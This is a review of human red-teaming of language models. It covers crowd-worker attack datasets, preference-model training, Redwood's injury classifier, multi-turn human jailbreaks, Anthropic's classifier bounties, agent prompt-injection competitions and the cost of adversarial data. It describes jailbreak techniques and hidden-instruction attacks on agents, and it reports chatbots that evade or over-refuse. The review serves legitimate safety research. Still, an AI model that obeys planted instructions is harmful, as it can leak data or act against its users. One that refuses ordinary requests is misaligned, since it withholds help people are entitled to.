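Workers often begin with profanity, which existing classifiers already catch. When Xu and colleagues suggested that they ask open questions about sensitive topics instead, the chatbots gave more unsafe replies and the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 crowd workers in the United States. Anthropic asked the workers to avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic and describe their plan before they started, but otherwise let them try what they liked. This freedom left gaps in the dataset. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although the models had trained on code, and Anthropic's own staff found successful role-play attacks of a kind missing from the dataset. Some workers also reused one template and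 changed only a word or two.

DeepMind gave its attackers narrower tasks. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that can look up evidence on the web, including rules against threats and financial advice. Each attacker received one rule and tried to make the chatbot break it. These attackers were more likely to get the chatbot to break their rule than people who were looking for harm in general, even though the second group saw the harm rules as examples. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people think of as a harm. The general instruction was still useful, because at least 19 of the 566 conversations collected with it revealed harms that none of the specific harm rules covered.

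*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's chat models, describes instructing annotators to write prompts that combined a topic with a technique. The topics were crime, hateful or harmful activities, and advice that only a qualified person should give. The techniques included false premises, misspelling and metaphor.

### Choosing between two replies

In Anthropic's interface, the chatbot offers two replies at each turn. The attacker picks the more harmful one, and the conversation continues from it. This gives the attacker two chances per turn to get a bad reply. It also gives the researchers a labelled pair without requiring them to define harm. Bai, Jones and colleagues trained on about 44,000 of these comparisons in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They also had a larger set of comparisons from people who asked for ordinary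 help and picked the better reply.

| Data | Size | Attackers | What people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 5,784 conversations | Crowd workers | Whether each reply is unsafe, and to how much of the population |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 44,000 comparisons | Crowd workers | Which of two replies is more harmful |
| Anthropic's red-team attacks | 38,961 conversations | 324 crowd workers | The same, plus the attack's success from 0 to 4 |
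| Sparrow | Attacks on 23 rules | Paid raters | Whether the chatbot broke the given rule |
| Llama 2 | 1.4 million comparisons, including helpfulness | Trained annotators | Which of two replies is safer |

The two Anthropic datasets overlap. The 17,739 attacks on one large model provided comparisons for training, and the other 21,222 were used mainly to compare models.

People agree much less about harm than they do about natural language inference. In a follow-up, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks. Agreement between the reviewers was 0.32 when they used all five levels of success and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the levels to success or failure, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Some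 judgements also need expertise that crowd workers usually lack, such as whether a chatbot's instructions for making a drug would work.

Specific rules also help raters agree. Sparrow's raters reached an agreement of 0.53, on a similar scale, when they judged whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules, but 0.37 on the same conversations when they judged whether the chatbot had said anything harmful.

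### The preference model and its loss

Researchers can't ask a person to judge every reply during training, so they first train a preference model to predict people's choices. (DeepMind and Meta call it a reward model.) It reads a conversation and a reply and returns a score, *r*. The standard training loss for one pair is

$$L=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

where *r<sub>c</sub>* is the score of the reply that should win and *r<sub>r</sub>* is the score of the other one. The fraction is the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first reply. In Anthropic's red-team data, the reply that should win is the one the attacker passed over.

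Suppose that someone asks for help with planning a bank robbery. One reply refuses and the other offers tips. At first the preference model scores the refusal 0.5 and the tips 1.5, so the difference is −1. Training pushes the scores in the right direction:

| Refusal's score minus the other's | Predicted chance that people prefer the refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
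| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

A pair in the first row changes the scores about 15 times as much as a pair in the last. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong, including pairs that people mislabelled.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If both replies are bad, the model learns which is worse, but not what a good reply looks like. Such pairs are common, making up 35% of Meta's safety comparisons. In another 47% both replies were safe, and the annotator chose a safe reply over an unsafe one in only the remaining 18%.

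Meta also changed the loss to account for how strongly people preferred one reply. The new loss subtracts a margin from the difference between the two replies' scores, and the margin is larger when annotators called one reply significantly better. With a margin of 1, a difference of 1 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta's safety model picked the same reply as people in 94.3% of the pairs with a strong preference, but in 55.3% of the pairs where people saw almost no difference, which is little better than guessing.

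Sparrow has a preference model too, along with a rule model that takes a conversation and one rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. Glaese and colleagues compared this design with a general classifier that only predicts whether a conversation breaks any rule, and trained both on fewer than 400 conversations. They measured how often each model gives a conversation that breaks a rule a higher score than one that doesn't. The rule model did so 85% of the time and the general classifier 77%. With half the training data, the rule model still reached 81%.

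### From scores to behaviour

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The red-team conversations are useful again at this point, because they supply prompts that invite harmful replies. Bai and colleagues used the reward

$$r_{\text{total}}=r-\lambda D$$

where *D* measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point and *λ* is 0.001. *D* typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was under 0.1. A score difference of 0.1 corresponds to people preferring one reply 52.5% of the time, so the penalty did little to stop the chatbot from chasing a high score. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was unnecessary.

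Companies can repeat the process with the improved chatbot, and Anthropic and Meta did so to different degrees. Anthropic updated its chatbots roughly weekly for about five weeks. During those weeks it collected 22,000 new helpfulness comparisons and no new red-team ones. All but about 2,000 of its 44,000 red-team comparisons came from conversations with the first chatbot, so its adversarial collection was close to a single round. Meta gathered new comparisons every week using its latest versions, and *HarmBench* (2024), a test of automated attacks on language models, describes the Llama 2 chat models as trained through several rounds of manual red teaming.

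This training works at least in part. Bai and colleagues found that chatbots trained only to be helpful were far easier to attack than those also trained on red-team conversations. DeepMind's Sparrow broke more rules under attack when it was trained only on people's preferences. Adding red-team conversations to its training prompts reduced the violations, as did rewarding it for following the rules, and doing both worked best. The final version broke the targeted rule in 8% of attack conversations.

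It improved little or not at all on the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they collected less data on these rules, to spare the attackers distress, and partly because a web search easily finds sources that support stereotypes or bad medical advice.

Some of the other evidence is circular. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger chatbots trained with reinforcement learning were harder to attack, but they measured this with the preference model whose score the chatbots had been trained to maximise. The attackers' own ratings of success showed no clear trend with size. Meta compared versions of Llama 2 trained with and without adversarial prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. The version trained with them gave safer replies and was about as helpful, but Meta, too, scored the replies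 with its own reward models.

### Screening replies with a classifier

The same conversations can train a classifier that checks each message while the chatbot runs. In Xu and colleagues' system, the classifier reads both the user's messages and the chatbot's planned replies. If it detects a problem, the chatbot proposes a random harmless topic instead.

People judged the replies to 180 held-out conversations in which workers had attacked various chatbots. The last column gives the share of replies that changed the subject in ordinary, friendly conversations.

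| Chatbot | Safe replies under attack | Subject changed in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 55.0% | – |
| Classifier trained on earlier data | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Classifier also trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the earlier data, which already included the adversarial messages from the 2019 study. The rise from 87.2% to 94.4% is a difference of 13 replies. The benefit of the new data is clearer on a larger set of test messages from held-out attack conversations, where the F1 for detecting unsafe messages rose from 60.7 to 80.8. It still reached 78.3 when the classifier saw only one message at a time, so most of the gain came from the attacks rather than the added context. However, the training and test conversations came from the same collection, and on three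 older tests the score fell by 1.5 to 2 points.

In the 2019 study, training on adversarial messages made a classifier flag more harmless ones, but here the new data seems to have reduced false alarms in ordinary chat. One possible reason is that the attack conversations contain more than 40,000 messages that people marked as safe, which gave the classifier many harmless examples from the same setting. When people compared the chatbot with and without screening, 47% preferred to talk to the screened version, but the difference from 50% could be due to chance.

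### Evasive replies and refusals

A sudden change of subject counts as a safe reply in these tests, so some chatbots scored well by avoiding anything difficult.

Xu and colleagues measured the trade-off in a chatbot that had no separate classifier. To train it, they used a classifier to find unsafe exchanges in the training data, replaced the replies with a change of subject, and varied the weight of these examples. They then tested the chatbot on conversations from Reddit and on polite conversations between crowd workers, using an older classifier to count the offensive replies.

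| Weight of the replaced examples | Offensive replies on Reddit | Subject changed on Reddit | Subject changed in polite chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 12.6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% | 0.2% |

Before this training, 10.0% of the chatbot's replies on Reddit were offensive by the same measure. At the highest weight, it changed the subject in about two-thirds of the conversations, though only about a tenth would otherwise have had offensive replies. Changing the subject was reasonable in some of those conversations because they were so unpleasant. The training had almost no drawback in polite conversations, so a test of over-refusal has to include harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects.

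Reinforcement learning produced a similar problem at Anthropic. Many early chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the red-team data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the range of the helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Anthropic's other method, which generates 16 replies and keeps the ones that score as least harmful, produced the version that was hardest to attack. Ganguli and colleagues think it was hard to attack because it was evasive.

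Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the data. Attackers always picked the more harmful reply, so the conversations got worse from turn to turn. After the first turn, the data contained few good answers to harmful requests. The preference model learned what a chatbot shouldn't do, and a flat refusal is enough to avoid that. The researchers wanted a chatbot that would explain why a request is harmful, and perhaps talk the person out of it, but they had few examples of this.

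Using more ordinary requests for help during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues also recommended that people pick the best reply instead of the worst, although workers in early trials found it confusing to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful answer. Meta nevertheless asked its annotators to do this. Its guidelines favour replies that deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and then give further information if possible. Meta also trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness so that one model wouldn't have to balance the two.

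DeepMind had attackers report whether its Sparrow model had broken a rule, and had raters in a separate task choose the best reply. This separation avoids confusion, but many of the raters had never worked with the rules and may have rewarded replies that broke them.

Reinforcement learning also had a side effect: it made Sparrow less likely to say that it didn't know when asked a question about people that the text didn't answer. Sparrow tended to give a stereotyped answer instead. Its average bias score on these questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype. The rule model couldn't prevent this because it judges one conversation at a time, and the bias is visible only across many.

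### Written principles and the remaining human work

*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, replaces the people who compared replies for harm with a language model that follows written principles. The method starts with a chatbot trained only on people's judgements of helpfulness. One aim was to get rid of evasive answers. Using a model as the judge removes the step that Bai and colleagues blamed, in which attackers choose the worse reply, but the method still uses people's attack prompts as part of its input.

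Other parts of the human work had already shrunk. Meta's annotators at first wrote both an attack and an example of a safe reply. After a few thousand examples, the company stopped asking for the replies because the chatbot's own were often more detailed than an average annotator's. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their human conversations for reinforcement learning, along with 369,000 that a language model had written to imitate human ones. These totals include prompts for both helpfulness and harmlessness. About 73% of the prompts were machine-written, and the chatbot learned about as efficiently from those as from the human ones. Sparrow was trained on a mixture of human attacks, machine-written attacks and conversations with itself.

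Developers also train new models on old attacks that people were paid to write. Meta trained its safety reward model on all 43,966 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons as well as its own data. According to *HarmBench*, the developers of the chatbot Koala used prompts from the same collection. All of these systems date from 2023 or earlier, so their proportions of human-written and machine-written data are a poor guide to what developers use in 2026.

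## Does harmlessness training hold up against new human attackers?

Researchers test whether a trained chatbot resists new attackers by having people attack it. Training has helped if attackers need more time for each success, or if a smaller share of their attempts succeed. If attackers learn to make attempts faster, though, the share that succeed can fall while the time per success stays the same. Attackers may also find a weakness that the training didn't cover, as annotators did when they used emoji to fool a hate-speech classifier.

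### Redwood's injury classifier

The cleanest measurement of how long attackers take comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed the next one, and a classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced a physical injury. The team chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training.

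The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled examples based on fan fiction. The team then added 18,910 training examples from three sources: attacks that contractors wrote by hand, GPT-3's paraphrases of those attacks, and attacks that contractors wrote with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The team removed an original example for each one it added, so all the classifiers trained on the same amount of data.

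With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the one trained on all three kinds of attack. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The second comparison is less precise, and the true increase could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 3.5-fold. In the main experiment, the team randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every day without revealing which one, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result.

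The training doesn't seem to have created new weaknesses. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its failures were ones that training hadn't fixed.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 100,033 examples that nobody had written to fool them. Each version missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries, or about 0.1%. Training on attacks made no measurable difference to ordinary performance, though a difference would have been hard to detect with so few misses. Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold: the classifiers rejected any sentence they gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little harm in this task, because the language model could propose another sentence, and people liked the filtered stories about as much as the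 unfiltered ones.

The team later judged the result more modestly and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. It had hoped for a classifier that never failed as far as anyone could tell, but this one still failed on some randomly chosen examples and made glaring mistakes. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes producing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it through.

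The classifier had also learned surprisingly little from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it would have let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples, although people had labelled two-thirds of them injurious. The longer attack times therefore probably reflect small changes in score near a very strict threshold. The team suspected that much of the gain came from recognising patterns typical of its contractors' attacks, and that the classifier might be no more robust to other attacks.

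Several choices may have contributed to this result. Contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died earlier, so the training data contained few blatant failures. Many contractors also reused simple tactics, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. More frequent updates might have forced contractors to vary their tactics. For these reasons, the team didn't treat the project as proof that the method fails.

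### Attacks over several turns

Someone trying to misuse a chatbot can keep sending it messages until it complies. By 2024, several defences had cut the success rate of automated attacks to nearly zero, but developers had mostly tested them with single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to attack four of these defences, each applied to a small Llama 3 model, over as many turns as they liked.

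The attackers tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each attacker had 30 minutes per request, and if the first attempt failed, up to two others could start from scratch. Against three of the defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Against the fourth, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks.

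This study mainly measured how often attackers succeed. Li and colleagues also found that successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, and these times had no clear relation to the success rate. But attackers had at most 30 minutes, and the averages leave out failed attacks, so they can't show how long the harder requests would have taken.

Over 90% of the successful attacks took more than one turn. This suggests that attackers had found a weakness that single-message tests miss, although the study had no comparison group limited to one message. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the results for people and programs directly, because people had several turns and the programs had one. The study also compared kinds of attack rather than defended and undefended models, so it doesn't show how much the defences slowed people down.

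Later work supports the same conclusion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) combined human attackers with automated attacks that adapt to the defence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences against which the reported attack success rate was zero.

### Anthropic's classifiers

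The largest tests of how long a chatbot can resist attackers involve separate classifiers as well as harmlessness training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier screens prompts and another screens replies for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models wrote most of the classifiers' training examples from a set of written rules, and people mainly tested the resulting system.

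The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a subject. Anthropic gave them ten questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (plausibly between 3,242 and 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and only nine showed it answering more than six.

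This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The attackers also found weaknesses outside the classifiers. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the way Anthropic graded the answers, and that would be little help to someone who needed correct instructions. One report seemed to contain answers to everything, but a software error had let the chatbot continue briefly after the classifier flagged its reply. A real attacker could have used that error just as well as a weakness in the classifier.

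Sharma and colleagues then ran a sample of the attackers' prompts on different versions of the model. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a version without harmlessness training, about 14% on a version with it, and 0.5% when both classifiers were added. Harmlessness training prevented only about an eighth of the successes. This fraction understates the training's effect on plain requests, since the attackers had little reason to submit prompts that the chatbot would obviously refuse. But it suggests that harmlessness training alone offers little protection against people who are trying to get around it.

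In a public demo soon afterward, some attackers did succeed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attackers had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. Even so, the demo shows that a system can resist thousands of hours of attacks and still have a weakness that someone will eventually find.

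In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the defence. They counted an attack as a serious break if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
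| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Attackers succeeded less often, and the largest improvement came from letting a classifier read each reply together with the prompt. The 2019 dialogue-safety study had also used context as part of its solution. The final system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, less than the prototype did.

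However, the numbers of breaks are small. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four breaks on average, but would produce one or none by chance about one time in nine. The bounty rules and questions also changed over time. The evidence that the newer designs are better than the first is reasonably good, but the last three rows are too close to rank.

It's less clear that attackers needed longer. Attackers reported that the universal jailbreaks against the first version took 27 hours on average. The one against the second version took 100 hours, and the five serious breaks of the third averaged 33. People spent about 1,736 hours in total attacking the final system, and the only serious break took 30 hours. These figures cover different kinds of success, and most are based on very few cases.

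The zeros in the last column also cover only people in the bounty programme. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the third version, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### Competitions to attack agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by sending email or changing files. An attacker may therefore want it to take harmful actions, not just write harmful text. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a government body, and several developers sponsored it. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers got every model to show every targeted behaviour.

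People could attack an agent directly in conversation or through indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%, so a model that holds up fairly well in conversation may be much weaker against hidden instructions. The competition had no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show that better defences led people to switch from direct to indirect attacks.

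The organisers also saved 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. With one saved attack per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With 10 to 100 attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all of the behaviours. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break.

Dziemian and colleagues report a later competition that covered only indirect attacks. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user. In 41 scenarios, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

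These rates can't be compared directly with the 27.1% from the first competition, which counts sessions instead of attempts. In the first competition, about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but the published overall rate per session is 12.7%. In the second, about 3.2% of attempts succeeded, or 12.8% of those that people submitted for judging. The scenarios and the definition of success also changed, so the similar totals don't show that agents were equally robust in both competitions.

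A low rate per attempt still leaves room for someone persistent. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If 8.5% of attempts succeed, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Against the safer model, where 0.5% succeed, a better than even chance takes 139 attempts, which is about 17 times as many but still not many for a determined person.

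Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures and some scenarios are harder than others. Over the whole competition, though, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so attackers weren't running out of things that worked. But Dziemian and colleagues gave them advantages that real attackers seldom have, such as seeing the agent's earlier conversation and knowing the exact action to aim for, so the rates are best read as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message.

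Gray Swan has made the competition a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a separate public bounty for attacks on deployed agents. The organisers planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. This keeps the test up to date but, as on Dynabench, makes results from different rounds hard to compare.

### How much protection is extra effort?

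AISI's tests are the best evidence that attacks are taking more work. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks in developers' systems, and Computer Weekly reports that the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find in one model as in another released six months earlier.

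This kind of delay can be real protection, because many people who would try something for ten minutes won't spend a week on it, and repeated attempts give a developer time to notice. Anthropic points out that it could monitor users who keep setting off its classifiers and fix the weaknesses those users find, though it did neither in the demo.

Partial protection can also matter if an attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues consider a weapon that takes several steps to make, and assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is then 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. However, this calculation treats the steps as independent. They aren't independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the same method works on nearly every question. This is why Anthropic's tests concentrate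 on finding universal jailbreaks.

The same AISI report supports the more pessimistic reading, since its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. AISI adds that the rise in effort applies only to certain kinds of request and to the models with the strongest safeguards. An attacker who finds one model too hard to jailbreak may be able to switch to another.

Redwood's training doubled the attackers' time, but the extra 13 minutes would discourage hardly anyone. Even the 30 hours that someone spent breaking Anthropic's final system is less than a working week. If other attackers can copy the method, they don't have to spend that time, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. In the second agent competition, some strategies worked with little change in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

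Making attacks take more effort therefore protects best when an attacker needs a long series of accurate answers from one closely monitored system. It protects agents much less, because someone who plants instructions on a web page may reach thousands of agents with the same text, and the attack can succeed if just one of them obeys and leaks a password or sends a payment.

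## What do human adversaries cost, and what makes them productive?

The next round of training data costs more when attackers take longer to fool a model, because researchers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Published prices are hard to compare because each project counts something different.

### What the studies paid

| Project | Pay or time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (standard data) | – | About $0.50 per validated example |
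| MNLI (standard data) | – | $0.64 per validated example |
| Adversarial NLI | On average 199, 355 and 284 seconds per verified example in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | About $1.00 per validated example |
| Beat the AI | $2 for up to five questions that beat the model | About $27,000, or $0.75 for each of 36,000 questions |
| Randomised question-answering study | $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each that fooled the model | About $50,000, or $0.33 for each of 150,000 questions |
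| Twenty-round study | Bonus for each verified error | About twice as much per example as standard data |
| Anthropic's red-team attacks | $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $20 an hour | $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation at the piece rate |

Kiela and colleagues got the prices for the three NLI datasets from the people who built them. The per-question figures for the two question-answering projects are the total cost divided by the number of questions. In Beat the AI, Bartolo and colleagues kept only questions that had fooled a model, and their total includes the cost of training the writers and checking the results. At $0.40 a question, the writers' fees would come to $14,400, so nearly half the budget may have gone to other expenses.

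Kaushik and colleagues paid for every question, including those written without a model. Their published sets suggest that about 13,600 of the 50,000 questions written against BERT fooled it. If so, the group writing against BERT earned about $9,500, or $0.70 per successful question and $0.19 per question written, compared with $0.15 for a standard question. Adversarial data therefore costs nearly five times as much as standard data if researchers keep only the successes, but only about a quarter more if they keep everything. Keeping everything made sense in that study, where a random sample of the questions worked about as well on adversarial tests as the successful ones. It made less sense in Adversarial NLI, where failed attempts helped much less than successful ones.

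Wallace and colleagues attribute the higher price of adversarial examples in their twenty-round study to the extra time people took to write and check them. Discarded examples explain little of the difference, since 7,684 of the 11,000 sentences written without a model passed checking, compared with 6,911 of those written against the updated model. Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are still better value, because accuracy with standard data soon levelled off.

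### The price of one usable example

If the verified error rate is *e*, researchers need 1/*e* submissions on average to get one confirmed error. They pay for writing all of them, but usually check only those that seem to have fooled the model. One usable example therefore costs

$$C=\frac{w+uk}{e}+b$$

where *w* is the cost of writing a submission, *k* is the cost of checking one, *u* is the share of submissions that the model appears to get wrong and *b* is the bonus for a confirmed error.

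In Adversarial NLI, 18.33% of submissions in the first round and 8.07% in the second produced a confirmed error, so each confirmed error took about 5.5 submissions in the first round and 12.4 in the second. In the third round, each took 11.6 submissions overall and 14.5 on Wikipedia passages alone.

Suppose writing a submission costs $0.10, checking one costs $0.20 and there is no bonus. The first two rows of the next table use the error rates from Adversarial NLI. The last two are hypothetical, with apparent errors that fail the check kept at 8.5% of submissions, as in the second round.

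| Verified error rate | Submissions per usable example | Checks per usable example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.33% (round 1) | 5.5 | 1.6 | $0.87 |
| 8.07% (round 2) | 12.4 | 2.1 | $1.65 |
| 4% | 25 | 3.1 | $3.13 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.5 | $11.90 |

The price rises slowly at first and then steeply. Going from 18% to 8% adds less than a dollar, while going from 4% to 1% adds almost nine. Checking also gets less efficient, because by the end most of the apparent errors people check are bad examples. Kiela and colleagues expected costs to rise with each round for this reason, but bet that each example would be worth more to researchers.

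Nie and colleagues report that writing time rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second, proportionally less than the number of submissions per confirmed error, which rose from 5.5 to 12.4. These times probably cover the search for one apparent error, whether or not it passed the check, because writers averaged only 3.4 tries in the first round and 6.4 in the second. If so, a confirmed error took about 5 minutes of writing in the first round and 11 or 12 in the second.

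Attackers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier system and produced one serious break. At $20 an hour, which Anthropic had paid some of its red-teamers in 2022, that time would have cost about $35,000. Competitions and bounties that pay only for successful attacks shift most of this cost to the attackers.

### Paying for errors without buying bad questions

A bonus for fooling the model encourages writers to look for its weaknesses, but also to submit ambiguous questions. In the randomised study, the bonus depended only on the model's answer, so a vague question could earn the same $0.15 as a clever one. Kaushik and colleagues checked about a fifth of the questions and discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were invalid, so submitting an occasional bad question carried little risk. Both Nie and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues paid the bonus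 only after other people had confirmed the label, which removes most of the temptation but requires checking every apparent model error.

Bartolo and colleagues reviewed a sample of each writer's work by hand. They checked 6 tasks if a writer had completed 10, 11 if the writer had completed 100, and 16 if the writer had completed 1,000. They disqualified writers who scored below 80% in this review and discarded all their work. Restricting the job to workers with Amazon's "Master" status did not substantially change quality but cut the rate of collection by nearly 90%.

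Flat fees become less attractive to annotators as models improve, because each task tends to take longer. *Beat the AI* paid $2 for every task, and the average task took 552 seconds against BiDAF, 722 against BERT and 686 against RoBERTa. Annotators therefore earned about $13 an hour against BiDAF, the weakest model, and $10 to $10.50 against the other two. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem by raising pay as the rounds got harder.

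Paying by the task also encourages speed. Bai and colleagues had a group of about 30 regular workers, roughly half on Mechanical Turk, where they were paid per task, and half on Upwork, a freelancing site. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80% to 85% of that group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because they took on more work and partly because their pay rewarded quick conversations. Quick conversations are cheaper, but they leave little time for attacks that build up over several turns.

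### Games

A game can reward several things at once, and players may work for less if they enjoy it. In *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) had players write yes-or-no questions to beat a RoBERTa model. Each player received a topic and a phrase. One player who received "playing card" and "is capable of" wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese."

Players earned 5 points for beating the model, plus 4 each for using the suggested topic and phrase. A failed attempt earned 3 points. Players lost 3 points if checkers' votes got their question thrown out, and 2 if the final answer differed from theirs. They received $4.40 for every 300 points. The extra points steered the content well, since 98% of the final questions used the suggested topic.

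The penalties look too small to deter invalid questions. A player who beat the model with one could earn 13 points and lose only 3, unless the organisers also took back the original points. The remaining 10 points were far more than a player earned for a valid question that failed to beat the model. Players still responded when the organisers introduced the penalty for discarded questions along with daily notices about rejected work. The share of questions whose answers the checkers confirmed rose by 4.8 percentage points. The questions also got easier, and the best model tested on them improved from 66% accuracy to almost 70%. Talmor and colleagues think players had become wary of questions that might be too hard for the checkers.

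After the organisers began showing players their own success rates in red, yellow or green, the average rate rose from 26.8% to 35% in ten days. There was no control group, so something else may have contributed.

Talmor and colleagues report an average cost of $0.17 per question, about half that of an earlier, non-adversarial version of the dataset. This average probably covers every question written, including those later discarded. In an average session, a player wrote 32 questions and checked 26, which under the published rules would earn about 260 points before deductions, or roughly $0.12 per question written. Players wrote 144,682 questions, and the researchers kept 14,343. If the $0.17 applies to every question written, each question in the final dataset cost about $1.70.

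*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) describes the game used to collect the FM2 fact-checking claims. The game deals with ambiguity more directly. An author writes a true or false claim based on a Wikipedia page, and another player, the voter, sees two claims and tries to identify the false one. A correct vote earns the voter up to 120 points. The voter's share shrinks with time and with each piece of evidence requested, and the author gets the rest, so if the voter gets 70 points, the author gets 50. If the voter guesses wrong, neither player gets any points.

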